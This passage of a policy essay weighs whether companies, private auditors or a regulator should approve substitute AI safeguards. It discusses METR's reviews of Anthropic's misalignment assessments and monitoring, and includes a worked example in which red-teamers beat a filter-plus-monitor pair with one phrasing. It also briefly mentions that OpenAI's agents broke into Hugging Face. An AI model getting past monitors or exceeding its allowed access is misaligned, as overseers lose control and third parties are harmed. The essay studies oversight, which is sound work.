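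Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated research, and the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge the conclusions. The company decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare the redactions significant, and the trust can also request a review at any time.

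Anthropic chooses the reviewers, with the trust's approval. Reviewers need experience testing for dangerous capabilities. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic and should not depend on it and similar companies for their survival. They can publish criticism as long as they leave out confidential information.

The timing of outside reviews limits what they can achieve. Anthropic ordinarily gives a report to the board and trust after the two officers have approved it, and sends it to reviewers within a week of doing so. Reviewers then have 30 days to comment. The company calls the practice an experiment and wants to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board and trust consider a report.

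### What METR's reviews could and could not do

METR, the non-profit that compared developers' frameworks, has reviewed Anthropic's reports more than once. Its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers the part of the August report on models acting against the company's intentions. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight".

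Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

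A model's limited capability is a poor basis for approving a substitute safeguard. If a model is safe mostly because it can't do much, its good record is weak evidence that the monitor works, and the next model may be able to do more. The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence did. An expert who had only the public report would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

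Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that it did neither, and that after hearing its comments they made only minor changes, none of which altered a conclusion. METR had no power to block anything. Its review came out about two months after the Risk Report and three months after the date the assessment covered, so it could not have affected the decisions to use those models.

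In the August report, Anthropic's own model, Claude, also reviews the company's assessment of misalignment. A model may well catch errors in a long document, but its approval should carry little weight when the question is whether models like it can be trusted.

An outside review can still change a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, and Anthropic planned changes in response. METR then published its original review alongside an updated one so readers could see the effect of its criticism.

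In mid-October Anthropic began giving METR much deeper access, which Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like". The update explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help attackers or competitors. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR's six-person team can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's analyses.

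The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this danger. A company and an outside reviewer could also disagree about whether a model has crossed the threshold that makes outside review compulsory, so it would be safer to let either of them declare that it has.

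The deeper access also made it harder for METR to show its evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a companion study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

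### What administrative law adds

Government agencies have been deciding requests for relief for much longer. The 1969 court decision about the Chicago radio station, best known for its warning against rules without a safety valve, also set out what the applicant and the agency must each do. An applicant "faces a high hurdle even at the starting gate" and must state the facts in detail, with supporting data. If it does, the agency must give the request a "hard look", but the agency need not study a vague plea in depth.

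The station gained little from its victory. The Federal Communications Commission reconsidered and refused again, and the same court upheld the second refusal in 1972. A court can force an adjudicator to give better reasons, but it often defers to the adjudicator's technical judgement.

The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed the subject in its Recommendation 2017-7. It advises agencies to do the following where they can:

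- set standards and procedures for granting waivers and exemptions, and make them public
- treat similar applicants similarly
- state how long each waiver or exemption lasts
- consider inviting public comments before approving one
- explain individual decisions in writing and publish the explanations
- consider revising a rule after approving many similar requests

The recommendation is not binding, but AI developers could follow its advice about publication by keeping a public register of every request and decision. Starting one now would take little work because they have far fewer rules than federal agencies. Without a register, nobody will be able to tell whether exceptions are staying rare, just as Coglianese and colleagues could not tell in *Unrules* how often federal officials lift obligations.

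### The case for leaving it to the company

A company's engineers know how a monitor works, which attacks have beaten it and how changing it would affect the rest of the system. They can also act at once. If someone publishes a jailbreak on a Saturday, users are better off if the company can change its filter that day. Most changes to safeguards are small, and an outside adjudicator that had to approve all of them would soon approve them without reading them.

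The company has a conflict of interest because it profits from approving its own request. Its good access doesn't guarantee good oversight either. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in a classifier. It then revised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons for the earlier period.

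Defenders of internal decisions can fairly answer that Anthropic found and disclosed this gap itself, and that an outside adjudicator might have missed it for just as long. They can also argue that lawsuits and lost customers give a company reason to be careful. These pressures work best for harm that people can see and trace to a product, and badly for a small increase in the chance of a catastrophe, because the company may collect years of revenue before anything goes wrong.

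The nuclear industry's way of dividing these decisions seems a reasonable model. Plant owners approve changes that pass a set of written tests, and the regulator decides on the rest. An AI developer could likewise strengthen a safeguard, or replace it with one that does better on tests fixed in advance, and report the change afterwards. The developer would need outside approval to remove a safeguard, weaken one or rely on a new kind of argument.

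### The case for private auditors

Governments have trouble hiring people who can evaluate the most advanced models, but several private groups already do this work. Anthropic is working with METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into in July. Private auditors can start without waiting for a new law, and companies may show them secrets they would be reluctant to give a government.

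In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many personal connections to AI companies, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

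Anthropic's policy bars a reviewer from having family, romantic or household relationships with anyone at the company. It doesn't mention friendships, shared offices or past relationships. Gyges points out that an accountant would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest after living with or dating the people being audited. Accenture raises a different concern because it announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to large businesses.

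The published reviews are some evidence that reviewers don't soften their criticism to please the companies. METR wrote that Anthropic's report was far from adequate, disputed how the company handled a threshold, and disclosed how much it had redacted. Social ties may still affect which questions a reviewer thinks to ask, and readers can't tell that from published criticism.

Gyges's argument about power is stronger. In September, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Those supervisors can report to an authority that the bank can't dismiss. METR can publish what it finds, but if Anthropic ignores the findings or ends the arrangement, METR has nobody to appeal to. A law could fix part of this problem by guaranteeing evaluators' access and preventing a company from dismissing them for an unwelcome finding.

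### The case for a regulator

A regulator can demand evidence, refuse a request and apply the same standard to every company. A common standard matters because a developer with a strict auditor may lose customers to one that hired a lenient auditor. Anthropic's policy favours outside oversight in the long run, and suggests that in the meantime independent bodies could review developers' safety arguments under voluntary arrangements.

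Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reaches a similar conclusion but is more distrustful. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even a sincere chief executive in that position has strong incentives to conclude that the company's next product is safe enough.

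Regulators have failed at this job too. FAA staff did not know enough about the 737 MAX's flight-control software to assess Boeing's work independently, and the NRC's inspectors missed weaknesses in San Onofre's evaluation of its new steam generators. An AI regulator would oversee a technology that changes faster and compete for staff with companies that pay far more. It might refuse good substitutes because nobody gets blamed for a refusal, or approve bad ones because it could not follow a company's argument.

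Those failures are a reason to separate the technical work from the decision. Embedded evaluators and government testers could examine the evidence and publish their findings, and the regulator could then decide whether the developer had met the standard. The regulator would still need a few people who can tell a good technical report from a bad one, but that is much easier than employing enough specialists to repeat every test. The European Commission could already work this way, since it can test models and order their withdrawal.

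### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined a federal law that would divide the work roughly as follows. Developers would have to assess their models' risks and submit to testing by outside evaluators working inside the company. The government could block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

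A wait that long would give outsiders time to examine a new model before the company depended on it. But METR's October review appeared about three months after the date it covered, so outside reviews would have to get faster to finish in that time.

Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The usual charge is that large companies ask for expensive rules because smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Amodei had expected this criticism, writing in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that supporting regulation had already brought Anthropic accusations of capture, hype and "doomerism".

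How much a law would burden Anthropic's rivals depends on whom it covers. California's main duties apply only to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue, and Anthropic also asks regulators in its policy to spare smaller developers unnecessary work. A federal law with a similar cut-off would do little to keep small companies out. It could still favour Anthropic over other large companies if it required practices that Anthropic had already adopted.

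Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and the evidence for that concern is better. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who had criticised OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, objected that the draft would override significant parts of state law and make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a company's AI system. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

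His November essay instead proposed that federal law should mostly set a minimum that states could exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both positions expose Anthropic to more risk. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with them, despite considering Anthropic's best safety practices "woefully inadequate". A better test of the company's position than the essay will be whether it supports the same terms once Congress has a bill to vote on.

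The risk of regulatory capture is a reason to be careful about who appoints, pays and can remove the evaluators. It is a weak argument for leaving decisions with the developers, because a company that judges its own substitute safeguards already has all the influence that a captured regulator could give it.

### One request from start to finish

The procedure below is an illustration, and no authority uses it. It combines rules and proposals described so far, with a few invented numbers where those sources give none.

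| Question | Answer in the illustration | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Who files? | A senior officer of the developer, before it makes the switch | Payment-card rules, which require senior managers to approve the risk analysis |
| Who decides? | A regulator, advised by evaluators with access to the company | Amodei's proposals |
| What must the developer prove? | Clearly and convincingly, that the substitute is at least as safe | The FAA's launch rules, with a stricter meaning of "equivalent" |
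| What can nobody waive? | The overall limit on risk, valid test methods, incident reports and the evaluators' access | Launch rules and the outside scans for payment-card firms |
| How long does it take? | 20 days for public comments, 30 for the evaluators' report and a decision by day 45 | FAA exemptions and Anthropic's review period; day 45 is invented |
| When does approval expire? | After six months, or earlier if the model changes | Anthropic's reporting cycle and OpenAI's experience with Astra |
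| What becomes public? | The request, the decision, the reasons and a note on any important redactions | Recommendation 2017-7 and METR's reviews |
| Who can appeal? | The developer or anyone who commented, within 60 days, and then to a court | FAA exemptions, widened because of Indian Point |
| When must the regulator reconsider the rule? | After three similar approvals | Recommendation 2017-7; the number is invented |

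Suppose the developer applies on 1 March to replace the 1% filter. It has tested the cheaper filter and the monitor together on 1,000 randomly chosen dangerous requests, and four got past both. If the pair really missed 1% of such requests, four or fewer would get past only about 3% of the time, so the developer has met the numerical part of the rule.

The evaluators then have new teams attack both systems for the same length of time. The teams need about 50 hours on average to break the required filter but only 15 to break the pair, because one unusual phrasing gets past both layers. A member of the public also asks whether the monitor acts before the user sees the answer, and it doesn't.

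On 15 April the regulator refuses the request and publishes both reasons, without revealing the phrasing. The developer has kept the required filter running, so the delay costs it money but does not put the public at extra risk. For the same reason, a missed deadline would count as a refusal, though the developer could complain to a court about the delay.

The developer retrains the monitor on different examples, makes the system hold each answer until the monitor has checked it, and files again on 1 June. This time four out of 1,000 new requests get through, and new attackers need about 55 hours. The regulator approves the pair on 16 July, for this model only and until 16 January. The developer must repeat the attack tests every month and return to the required filter if the average falls below 50 hours.

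A biosecurity group that had commented on the request appeals in August because the tests were all in English. The regulator has to answer on the record. It could leave the approval in place and order tests in other languages, or suspend the approval if early results were bad.

An emergency would need different treatment. If someone published a jailbreak for the required filter, waiting 45 days would leave the model exposed. The developer could add protections immediately without permission, because extra protections don't depart from the rule. If it had to switch off the broken filter, it would notify the regulator within a day and could use the replacement for 14 days while it prepared a full request. After that, it would need approval or have to withdraw the affected service. Anthropic's old clause on interim measures had no such time limit.

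The regulator could keep the workload manageable by rejecting requests that lack proper data, as the court in the radio case allowed. Earlier decisions would help later applicants see what evidence they needed, but each developer would still have to test its own system, since a monitor that works on one model may fail on another.

By the following year, two more developers have received approval for similar pairs of safeguards. The regulator now has to consider changing the rule to accept any combination that misses at most 1% of random requests and withstands skilled attackers for 50 hours. It would publish the proposal for comment, and if it adopted the change, developers could use such a combination without asking for approval.

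The three approvals would show only that the rule had been too strict about which methods it allowed, so the regulator should also check incident reports and newly discovered jailbreaks for signs that a 1% miss rate or a 50-hour limit is too lenient.
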